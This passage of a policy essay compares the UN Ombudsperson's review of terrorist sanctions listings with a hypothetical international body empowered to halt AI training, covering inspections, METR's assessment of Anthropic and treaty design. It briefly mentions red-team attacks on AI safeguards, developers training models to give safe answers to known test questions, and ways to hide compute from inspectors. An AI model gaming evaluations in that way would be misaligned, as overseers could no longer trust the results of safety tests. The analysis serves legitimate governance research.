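The office has demonstrably changed the list, because successful petitioners come off it and States no longer have to sanction them. It probably also helped some European governments defend the remaining sanctions at home, as Calmy-Rey tried to do in 2010. It may have made some governments more willing to propose names in 2011 and 2012, but the killing of bin Laden and the Committee's changing priorities make that short increase hard to interpret.

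It is not known whether the Ombudsperson led governments to freeze more money or enforce the travel ban better. Finding out would require records, collected in the same way before and after 2009, of the names governments considered proposing, the accounts they searched for and the reasons they gave for doing nothing. Governments keep much of this information secret, and the UN did not collect it systematically when it could have made the comparison.

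## What the Ombudspersons report about their independence

The Ombudsperson sometimes has to tell governments, including permanent members of the Security Council, that they have not justified a listing. All four people who held the post up to 2025 said publicly that the office lacked the independence this requires. They said so mostly in their regular reports to the Council, which are first-hand but not neutral. An Ombudsperson who asks for a better contract stands to gain from it, and one who hopes for reappointment has a reason to leave out the worst incidents. Still, most complaints concern contracts, vacancies and budgets, which are fairly easy to check.

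### A consultant without a separate office

The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson in consultation with the Committee, so the governments that make the listings have a say in who reviews them. The UN hires the Ombudsperson as a consultant, not a staff member. According to the *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, the Ombudsperson had the same contract terms as the experts who advise sanctions committees. But those experts work under a committee's direction, while the Ombudsperson is supposed to be independent of the Committee.

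In June 2024 Guterres reappointed Malanjum until February 2027, the longest service that UN rules allowed. A fixed limit can help independence, because an Ombudsperson who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. But the appointment did not guarantee his pay for that long. In March 2025 Malanjum reported that his contract depended on budget approval and that the UN could not secure funding for longer periods. He therefore lacked the security of a judge with a guaranteed term, who can rule against a powerful government without worrying about next year's salary.

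Consultant status also caused trouble at borders. The office's staff travel on a UN *laissez-passer*, which is similar to a passport, but Malanjum was not entitled to one. Officials in various countries did not recognise the certificate he carried instead, so the Secretariat gave him an extra "certification of employment" to show them. He complained that this undermined "any semblance of independence", and it could also put him at risk in countries where he had to question officials about a terrorism case.

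The office is not a separate UN body, and the Security Council Affairs Division, part of the UN's political affairs department, administers both the office and the Committee. The Ombudsperson has no formal authority over the office's staff or spending. A legal officer who helps write a report criticising a government's evidence may therefore depend for promotion on managers who work with that government every day. Malanjum was also concerned that the arrangement could make it look as if the department and the Committee were able to influence him.

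The office, which handles classified material, also lacked suitable premises. In March 2024 it had still not moved to the secure space that the UN's security department recommended. The Secretariat could not find an alternative and considered an upgrade uneconomical because the building was due for major renovation, so it helped with temporary precautions.

The Ombudsperson has no deputy. If the Ombudsperson resigns or falls ill, nobody else has the authority to finish a review.

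### What happens to petitions when the post is vacant

| Ombudsperson | In office | Gap before a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberly Prost | 2010 to July 2015 | Short |
| Catherine Marchi-Uhel | 2015 to 7 August 2017 | Almost a year |
| Daniel Kipfer Fasciati | 2018 to 17 December 2021 | About two months |
| Richard Malanjum | February 2022 to 1 October 2025 | Committee approved a successor in October 2025 |

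*Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (Wexels-Riser, 2018), by the office's legal officer, describes the first six months after Marchi-Uhel left. The staff worked from instructions she had written, to which the Committee did not object. They could check whether a new petition was admissible, ask governments for information and draft the factual parts of a report, but they could not make recommendations.

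One petition had already used every ordinary extension for gathering information. The Committee extended that period by another three months while it waited for a new Ombudsperson. By February 2018 the petition had been in the information-gathering stage for more than ten months, and the petitioner opposed any further extension.

The vacancy also affected access to secret evidence. Some governments had made their access arrangements with Marchi-Uhel personally, so her successor had to make them again. Her departure could therefore interrupt access even to classified information that governments were willing to share.

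During the same months, the Committee removed a key point of Marchi-Uhel's analysis from the summary of reasons it sent to one petitioner. The Council's rules allowed the Committee to remove material only to protect security or confidential information, but Wexels-Riser reported that the members had given other reasons. The Committee approved three other summaries unchanged. A sitting Ombudsperson might not have been able to stop the change, but would have had more standing to object than a legal officer.

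Kipfer Fasciati tried to prevent another long gap by giving notice on 3 June 2021, more than six months before he left, but the UN had not appointed a successor when he wrote his last report. His final day was also the day the office's mandate was due to expire. He warned in that report, *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Ombudsperson* (Kipfer Fasciati, 2021), that "nothing can be taken for granted" at such a moment. Even reverse consensus was open to negotiation each time the Council renewed the mandate.

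He had proposed that the office's legal officer serve as deputy when there was no Ombudsperson, which he said would cost nothing extra, but the Council seemed unlikely to adopt the idea. He then asked the Committee to let the legal officer handle a few urgent tasks until a successor arrived, such as extending deadlines and presenting two finished reports. Some members refused. The legal officer's job had also recently become vacant, so even this limited plan depended on filling it.

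Six petitions were open when the Ombudsperson left. He had submitted two reports ahead of their deadlines, one on his second-to-last day, so that his successor would not have to restart those cases. It was still unclear who would present them to the Committee. Three other petitions were at the information-gathering stage and could go no further without an Ombudsperson.

Kipfer Fasciati's coming departure had already affected one interview. The petitioner's own country had refused to let him meet the petitioner in person. They could have postponed the interview, but nobody knew when the next Ombudsperson would start, so they held it by video with the petitioner's consent. In another case, a petitioner's lawyer was considering a lawsuit like Kadi's if the vacancy delayed the case.

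European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022) dates Malanjum's appointment to January 2022, and he took office the next month. This vacancy was much shorter than the previous one, but the Council still had no backup for the next one.

A government that wants to keep a listing loses very little from delay, because the sanctions continue while the post is vacant. Kipfer Fasciati blamed the absence of a backup on a lack of political consensus and did not accuse any government of wanting the post empty.

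### Malanjum's complaints and the Council's reply

The Secretariat had taken some informal steps since 2016 to make the office more independent. It involved the Ombudsperson in recruiting staff, and in November 2023 it told the Committee that those staff would work only on the office's business. Malanjum accepted that these steps helped with immediate problems. However, they depended on the goodwill of the Secretariat's current leaders, and their successors could change them.

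He wanted the UN to make him an "official other than a Secretariat official", which would have given him authority over his staff and benefits similar to theirs. He thought the change would cost very little. The Committee had considered the idea in 2016 without reaching consensus. If he was right about the cost, money was probably not the main obstacle.

In resolution 2734, the June 2024 renewal, the Council told the Secretariat to "further strengthen" the office's capacity, where earlier resolutions had said "continue to strengthen". It also mentioned resources for translation. But Malanjum was still a consultant nine months later. In September 2024 he had written that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage his staff independently, but that the office still lacked full autonomy. He was also concerned about who would protect the staff's independence if there was no Ombudsperson.

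In the same report he warned States not to "attempt to influence or coax" him towards a particular outcome. He did not say that any government had tried, although he would have had little reason to write this if none had come close. The Ombudsperson can't avoid the risk by limiting contact with governments, because the office depends on their information.

The UN's cash shortage gave officials outside the office another kind of control over its work. The shortage delayed an interview with a petitioner, who agreed to wait. Malanjum did not think the delay had made the review unfair, but he said it should not set a precedent. Slow translation also delayed his decisions on whether to accept new petitions. The shortage affected the whole UN, so there is no reason to think anyone was singling out the Ombudsperson. But if travel money can run out, a government could obstruct a review without threatening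 the Ombudsperson.

Malanjum submitted his resignation on 4 March 2025, effective 1 October, more than sixteen months before his appointment was due to end. His March report gives no reason. He hoped seven months' notice would avoid a gap. The Committee approved his successor, Vera Ngassa, in October, after a much faster search than the one that followed Marchi-Uhel's departure. Any time between his last day and her first would still have left petitioners without a reviewer.

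### A Committee without a chair

The Committee's leadership has also been interrupted. The chair, normally an ambassador from one of the Council's elected members, runs its meetings and manages requests for listing and delisting. Council members negotiate who will chair all the sanctions committees as a package, so a dispute over one committee can delay appointments to the rest.

Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) describes how this happened in 2026. The United States first objected to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee, and Colombia gave way in December 2025. A harder dispute then arose over Iran. Britain, France and the United States maintain that earlier UN sanctions on Iran are back in force, along with the committee that runs them. China and Russia do not recognise that committee and would not accept a package that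 included it. Colombia proposed dealing with the Iran committee separately, but China and Russia were uncomfortable with that too.

The dispute was unrelated to the 1267 list, but it left the Committee without a chair from the start of the year. Members were still deadlocked at the end of June, and the committees had by then gone without chairs for longer than at any time since at least 1979. Each month's Council president took over the most urgent tasks. Some members apparently wanted to keep this work to a minimum because they thought normal business would reduce the pressure to reach a deal.

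The Committee could still make decisions. It added a name on 26 March (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026), removed seven in May, amended another entry on 8 July (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry*, 2026), and removed three more names in October. But none of these decisions began with a petition to the Ombudsperson, so they do not show whether petitioners had to wait longer.

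The previous year offers better evidence of whether a missing chair slows cases. The Committee had no chair until 29 May 2025, when Council members chose Denmark's Christina Markus Lassen, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025). Until then the Council president acted as chair, according to the UN Security Council's *Lettre datée du 6 février 2025* (2025). The Committee still delisted Lionel Dumont that February, and on 7 March it heard Malanjum's report on another petitioner. The wait for that hearing was 85 days, within the range of 56 to 101 days for the four reports the Committee heard in 2024, when it had a chair. The missing chair does not seem to have slowed these cases.

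A long vacancy could still hurt petitioners, because the countdown to a recommended delisting cannot start until the Committee has considered the report, and someone has to call that meeting. The petitioner in Case 112 was particularly exposed. Malanjum sent the case to the Committee in March 2025, a week after he resigned. If the review used every ordinary extension, the report was due in January 2026, just as the Committee lost its chair again. The petitioner may have faced a change of Ombudsperson and then a Committee doing only its most urgent work.

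### Whether dependence has made Ombudspersons cautious

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that the Committee has followed the Ombudsperson's recommendations despite these weaknesses. Prost gave this view some support in a 2014 report, quoted in the *Compendium*, where she said that autonomy had been "achieved in practice", although the UN had never established a separate office.

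The Ombudspersons also took on awkward cases, including that of Zayn al-Abidin Muhammad Hussein, better known as Abu Zubaydah, whom the United States had waterboarded. Marchi-Uhel returned in October 2017, after leaving office, to present her report on him, and the Committee delisted him while he was still held at Guantánamo Bay. This is only limited evidence of independence, because sanctions made little practical difference to a man in American custody and the United States may not have resisted.

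Kipfer Fasciati bluntly criticized the governments' evidence in his last report. In one case, States relied entirely on poor intelligence and kept repeating allegations that the petitioner's home country had investigated and failed to confirm. They had also attributed a government's military training camp to Al-Qaida. In another case, he found that some of the information behind the original listing came from torture. The report shows that he was willing to criticize governments, although he was about to leave and had no reappointment to lose.

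But the Committee's record of following recommendations cannot show whether an Ombudsperson was cautious in making them. If the evidence in a case is evenly balanced, an Ombudsperson who needs a new contract might give a powerful government the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing the influence. The Committee would then keep the name on the list, as recommended, and its record would remain perfect.

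This could explain the lower success rate after Prost left, but so could stronger evidence and harder cases. A better test would compare an Ombudsperson's recommendations before and after the final reappointment. For his last six decided cases, Malanjum submitted two reports before his reappointment in June 2024 and four afterwards, and half of the cases in each group ended in delisting. Six cases are far too few to settle the question, and his funding remained uncertain after the reappointment.

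To check whether the Ombudspersons have been independent in practice, someone independent would have to read their confidential reports alongside the governments' evidence. Until then, outsiders have to judge their independence largely by the office's contract, staffing and budget, so weaknesses in these damage its legitimacy even if every Ombudsperson has been fearless. The Ombudspersons' public complaints are some evidence that they were not timid, but complaining about a contract is safer than telling a permanent member of the Security Council that its secret evidence is wrong.

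## How an AI training halt would differ from a terrorist listing

No international body can order an AI company to stop training a model. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, but governments have so far agreed only to voluntary standards and talks. A comparison with the 1267 list therefore has to rely on a draft treaty and a recent case in which an outside evaluator examined an AI company's secret data.

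### A draft agreement

One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The United States and China would be the Council's only members at first, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly.

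The restrictions would depend on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The coalition would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the computation the ban would allow.

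Inspectors would therefore have to show only that a training run was too large, not that the model was dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. An AI halt body that acted only when a developer crossed a danger threshold would have a harder job because it would need evidence of what a model could do or how fast the developer was improving it. Even the draft leaves some of these judgments to officials, who could change the limits and would have to decide which AI research to prohibit.

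To find violations, intelligence and police agencies would trace AI chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, at least initially, and would interview researchers. If a country or company kept violating the halt, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the work directly.

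Scher and colleagues suggest when the restrictions might end for everyone, for example once researchers have a several-year track record of solving AI safety problems. That would not help a company that thinks inspectors have misread its records. The company would need its own appeal, heard by someone who could see the evidence.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

The draft acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The American government has since argued against international control of AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July, the UN Secretary-General called for a global system of governance at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Brookings, 2026).

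On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was reportedly considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Until it does, a company can ignore an auditor's warning without breaking the law.

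A US executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of the most advanced AI systems. The government kept the framework confidential, and on 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The rules of the review do not expose any company's secrets, so this request was much easier to grant than one for the evidence in a particular case.

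The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), called it AI. The channel could one day carry a warning about a dangerous training run, but the announcements do not commit either government to stop one.

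### What evidence a halt might rest on

Intelligence about hidden data centres most closely resembles the evidence behind the 1267 list. If an American agency learned from an informant that a company was training a banned model at an undeclared site abroad, it could show its report to a few cleared officials, or to a reviewer under something like the Ombudsperson's access arrangements. It could not safely show the report to the government hosting the site, which might identify the informant.

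But other people can check the claim without seeing the report, because inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and measure the electricity. The Ombudsperson has no comparable way to check whether two men met in Sarajevo in the 1990s. An inspection still depends on the host government letting inspectors in before the operator moves the chips, and it may not show what the chips were used to train six months earlier. Small sites are also easy to miss, since 16 H100s fit into two ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might later.

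Developers test models months before releasing them, and never release some of the models they test. An outside evaluator who signs a nondisclosure agreement can see a company's confidential test results. A competitor can't, and the company would have good reason to keep the results from a foreign government that has its own AI companies. A second evaluator can repeat a test if the developer has kept the model and allows access to it. Forecasts and staff opinions are harder to recheck.

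A second reader can find errors in an AI company's assessment of its own risks. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report with access to some unpublished material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR considered the survey weak evidence and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had no other evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

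The evidence for an AI training halt may include technical details that are dangerous to publish. An evaluator might find that a new training method produces the same model with a tenth of the computation, or that a model can give working instructions for a biological weapon. In a terrorist listing, a government can often hide an informant's name and still reveal what the informant said. With these technical findings, the content itself is dangerous, so redaction may leave nothing useful. Only a few specialists could safely read the full evidence, preferably on premises where they cannot copy it. Another specialist could repeat the experiment to check the finding, but each repetition teaches one more person how to do it, and the experiment might be illegal under the draft agreement.

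### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If that research speeds up enough, each model could help build a better one faster than anyone outside could assess the risks. METR's staff conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

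Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The evaluators disclosed in the report that the company had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, also called the details commercially sensitive and acknowledged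 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The safety reason for the redactions is serious. If the evidence shows other companies how to go faster, publishing it worsens the problem METR was investigating. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served, though someone who can read the full version could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

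Readers could still examine much of the argument. METR published its analysis of a combined score from many AI tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Readers could not check the judgments that depended on this evidence.

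Besides the redactions, the assessment was limited because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. The Ombudsperson has a similar problem with governments. But Anthropic controlled the evidence in an assessment of itself, whereas no petitioner decides what the Ombudsperson may publish.

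The case also shows how hard a danger threshold would be to apply. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company conceded in an unpublished version that the figure could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. If a treaty had required a halt once the pace of progress doubled, honest reviewers with full access could have disagreed about whether to order one.

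### Five differences that affect review

The 1267 list affects particular people and organisations, many of whom have little money and no government willing to help them. A training halt would affect large companies, their investors and customers, and perhaps every developer in the world above a certain size. An AI company can afford lawyers, usually understands its own technology better than any reviewer, and often holds the most important evidence, whereas the Ombudsperson's petitioners rarely see the evidence against them. The reviewer of a halt would therefore worry more about whether the company had disclosed everything than about whether it could answer the case.

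An AI halt body would have to ask who holds the missing evidence before deciding which side its absence should count against. Malanjum could treat missing information as a sign that a listing was unjustified, because governments held the information and wanted the listing to continue. If an AI company is withholding the records, the same rule would reward it for hiding them. A small developer accused by a foreign intelligence agency is much closer to the position of Kadi or the Swedes listed with Al Barakaat.

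A wrongful listing can ruin a person's life for years but does little harm to the rest of the world, whereas a wrongful halt could delay useful medicines and software for millions of people. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chekkouri's petition to the Ombudsperson took 14 months, so an American developer could win a case of that length and still lose its lead. It could resume training from a saved copy of the model, but no ruling could restore its position. A review would therefore have to take weeks rather than months, at least where competitors were still free to train. Stopping everyone at once would protect each company's position, but a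 mistaken halt would then do more harm overall.

The harm from wrongly ending a measure differs even more. A person who comes off the 1267 list by mistake might finance an attack that kills many people, but the Committee can list that person again. Scher and colleagues fear that wrongly allowing a training run could lead to human extinction. Many researchers put the risk from AI far lower than the Institute does, and a single run would carry only part of it. But even a smaller disaster might be impossible to reverse, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every copy and everyone who uses it.

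Suppose a wrong release would do 100 times as much harm as a wrong halt. To minimise expected harm, a body would then set its standard of proof at roughly a 1 per cent chance of danger and order a halt whenever the chance was higher. About 99 of every 100 halts ordered near that threshold would turn out to have been unnecessary, even if the body had estimated every risk correctly. A reviewer would therefore have to judge the body by how it reached its estimates, rather than by how often the danger proved real. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed ratio of harms, which secret evidence cannot settle, so governments would have to argue about that ratio openly.

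Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about terrorists. An Ombudsperson may still have to consider a telephone call from fifteen years ago. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 3.6 over the 14 months of Chekkouri's case. A developer could then match a model trained at the draft's legal limit with less than a third of the computation, well inside the range where it would need only approval. The computation needed may be falling even faster now if METR is right about the pace at Anthropic.

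Old evidence usually helps the Ombudsperson's petitioners, since a threat from ten years ago may have passed. Old evidence about an AI model can understate or overstate the case for a halt. A test that found the model harmless months ago may not have covered what users can now do with it. A capability that seemed alarming then may since have become common in other companies' models, so halting one developer would achieve little. A reviewer would need to reconsider each halt every few months, without waiting for the developer to ask.

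Most of the States that enforce the 1267 list have few listed people within their borders, and freezing a stranger's account does almost no harm to their own interests. A training halt would require the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, to act against companies they consider vital to their economies and security. Both have vetoes in the Security Council, and under the draft they would be the first two members of the Executive Council. If that council needed both votes, either government could protect its own companies by refusing to agree that they had broken the rules.

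A reviewer of terrorist listings mainly has to guard against governments that accuse people on poor evidence. A reviewer of halts would also have to guard against a government that hides good evidence about its own companies or exaggerates the evidence about a competitor's, so it could not rely on information from the host State alone. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to collect their own information, because neither would believe that the other had declared all its chips.

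## Which features an AI halt body could copy

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities "until it deems it safe" to continue. The order would have no end date, and only governments could use the dispute procedure. A developer that thought the order was a mistake would have to persuade its own government to complain, as people on the UN list had to before the focal point existed. The Ombudsperson's procedure could solve much of this problem, but parts of it would work badly for AI. Suggestions below without a named source are inferences from the UN's experience.

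### Review before a halt, or within days

The UN reviews a listing only after the sanctions have begun, and Chekkouri's review took 14 months. Courts accepted that suspects get no warning before the sanctions begin, because a suspect who was warned could move the money.

An AI halt body would not need surprise to block most training runs. Under the draft, a run large enough to need approval could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre had agreed in writing. By then the developer would have handed over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. If an inspector refused, a reviewer could hear the developer's objection before training began.

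If a run is already under way, the halt body could stop it at once for perhaps ten days and have the order reviewed within that time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a ten-day halt would use up about a twentieth of it. Warning the operator of a hidden data centre would give them time to move the chips, just as warning a suspect would give them time to empty a bank account. Inspectors would therefore have to arrive unannounced, and the review would follow.

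Prior review matters most when a government wants to use force. The draft would let governments sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort if they had "credible evidence" of a serious violation, and its Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. By then, no reviewer could undo the damage, and the attack might have destroyed the evidence. After Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors "lost continuity of knowledge" about nuclear material there, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Even a two-day review might prevent a mistaken attack, although a government that expected a catastrophe within hours would probably not wait for the review.

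Rapid review could fail if the halt body issued one ten-day order after another. A second order against the same model should therefore require new evidence and the reviewer's consent.

### A panel instead of one lawyer

Before 2009, no independent person had seen the evidence behind a UN listing. A developer halted on secret intelligence would complain of the same thing. But the Ombudsperson decides alone, and the UN has given the post to judges, who can notice that two accounts of a meeting conflict but probably can't tell whether a model passed a test by itself or with help from the staff.

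A panel of three could consist of a judge and two specialists in testing AI models. The judge would run the procedure and decide what evidence the developer could see, and all three would vote on whether the evidence justified the halt. If they disagreed, the panel should publish the vote and the minority's reasons, because governments need to know how uncertain the evidence is.

Specialists without a conflict of interest would be hard to find. Many of the people who can evaluate the most advanced models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or rely on developers for access. A standing list of perhaps thirty specialists would make it easier to exclude anyone with ties to the company or its competitors. The specialists would also have to accept limits on their later jobs, because they would leave knowing the company's methods.

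Under the draft, both the government requesting an inspection of a suspected site and the government being inspected would have to approve the inspectors. If the same rule applied to the panel, either government could keep a seat empty by withholding approval. The two governments could instead approve the whole list in advance and let the judge choose from it.

Reviewers also need more job security than the draft gives its most senior official, whom the Executive Council could recall during a four-year term. In remarks published by the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023), Malanjum said that nobody had ever approached him about how to do his work. Even so, his insecure contract gave outsiders a reason to doubt his independence. A single long term with guaranteed pay would largely remove that reason.

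The specialists should repeat the most important tests where this is safe. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and no one got past them in all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people did so within five days. If a panel reproduces a dangerous result, it has strong evidence of danger, but if it fails to, it may not have tried hard enough.

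### Testing intelligence supplied by governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has more ways to check foreign intelligence than the Ombudsperson. Governments provide this intelligence voluntarily, and it is a very small part of the information the agency uses, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. For each country, a group of specialists compares all the information with that country's declarations and inspection results, and the agency asks its government to explain any inconsistencies. The IAEA (2014) told its members that these groups used structured methods to reduce bias.

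The agency had to use these methods in a dispute over Iran. In 2005 it learned of more than a thousand pages of documents, supplied by one member State, that suggested Iran had studied how to build a nuclear weapon. According to the IAEA (2011), its staff questioned that State about its forensic checks on the documents and about the underlying sources. They also received information from more than ten other States, studied satellite images and interviewed people who had taken part in the work. In 2008 they showed Iran some of the material. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names and places but dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries. The agency found the information "overall, credible".

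An AI halt body could question the governments that supply intelligence in the same way. As Ombudsperson, Marchi-Uhel rarely learned the source of the summaries governments sent her, whereas the IAEA asked for the source. The panel should also look for confirmation from a separate source, since two intelligence agencies may have bought the same forged document. An inspection of the data centre would often provide that confirmation.

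The IAEA's experience gives less reason to hope that an accused government will accept the findings. The agency could not show Iran everything, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the suppliers of the information to let him share as much as possible (*Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). The agency also had to deny that it was hiding information about Iran (IAEA, *Recent Media Report on Iran*). In June 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked it twice, Iran called another of the agency's reports a "tool of political pressure", according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026).

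An article in Russia in Global Affairs, a Russian foreign policy journal, criticized the IAEA for having no trusted procedure for handling intelligence from third parties. It said such intelligence lay behind almost all findings that a State had broken its nuclear obligations. The IAEA's statement that this intelligence makes up a very small part of the total could also be true, since most countries' cases are routine and don't need it. An AI halt body would probably also use little intelligence in ordinary monitoring but rely on it heavily in the most important disputes.

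### Access arrangements that outlast the reviewer

The first Ombudsperson served a full term without a standing access arrangement with the United States, and some later arrangements had to be made again when a new Ombudsperson took over. Governments could avoid both problems by signing access arrangements when they join an AI treaty, with the office rather than a particular reviewer. Large developers could sign similar arrangements for their code and test results.

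The draft would make such arrangements difficult. Its technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received. An American agency with an informant in a Chinese company would be reluctant to hand its report to such a body. Developers in each country would fear that their training methods would reach the other country's government. The panel would need its own secure premises and an exemption from the disclosure rule.

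If a government still refuses to share its evidence, the halt body should not be allowed to rely on it. This rule would also stop governments from privately persuading the officials who order a halt with material the panel has never examined. Four judges noted this weakness in the UN system in *Al-Dulimi*.

### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Ombudsperson mainly has to protect governments' secrets. An AI panel would also have to protect the developer's secrets while examining its computers, and the UN procedure offers little help with this. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more useful here because its inspectors may have to enter commercial plants and military sites. Its "managed access" rules let the inspected State cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The State must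 then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it concealed had nothing to do with the suspected violation.

The AI draft has similar protections. Officials could read training code and data under supervision, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that is not yet feasible. A panel could also protect companies by asking narrow questions, such as how much computation a training run had used, without looking at the rest of the company's work.

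Managed access works less well when the secret is the suspected violation. An inspector can test a chemical plant for nerve agent without learning how the company makes its pesticide. But a more efficient training method could be both a developer's most valuable secret and the reason for the halt, in which case at least one specialist would have to study it in full.

The chemical rules are also largely untested in hostile conditions. They cover "challenge inspections", which one State can demand of another at short notice, and no State demanded one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

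### Separate standards for facts and risks

Prost had to devise her own standard of proof. An AI halt body should publish its standard before its first case, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing one to suit the company involved. It should also decide what happened separately from how dangerous it was.

Suppose governments agree to halt any run with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An anonymous report has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and if it is true, the run has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. The overall risk is 1 per cent (5 per cent of 20 per cent), so the rule would justify a halt even though the report was 95 per cent likely to be false. A competitor could stop almost any run by making a frightening enough accusation.

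The rules could instead require the body to show that the reported facts were more likely true than false before it imposed a long halt. It could still order an inspection or a ten-day pause on weaker evidence. The drawback is that one in twenty such reports would be true, and inspectors might not confirm it in time. But without some test of the facts, the fear of a large enough disaster could justify a long halt on almost any evidence.

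Finke sees a related problem with asking an expert council to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe. Governments might disagree with the council about which risks to count and how cautious to be, and might see its judgment as a limit on their sovereignty. A panel that decided narrower questions, such as whether a model had passed a particular test, would leave more of these choices to governments.

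Finke also warns that companies would work hard to meet any condition for ending the limits, whatever its purpose. The halt body should therefore publish the standard but keep the exact test questions secret. Otherwise, developers could train their models to give safe answers to those questions.

### Questions, answers and reasons

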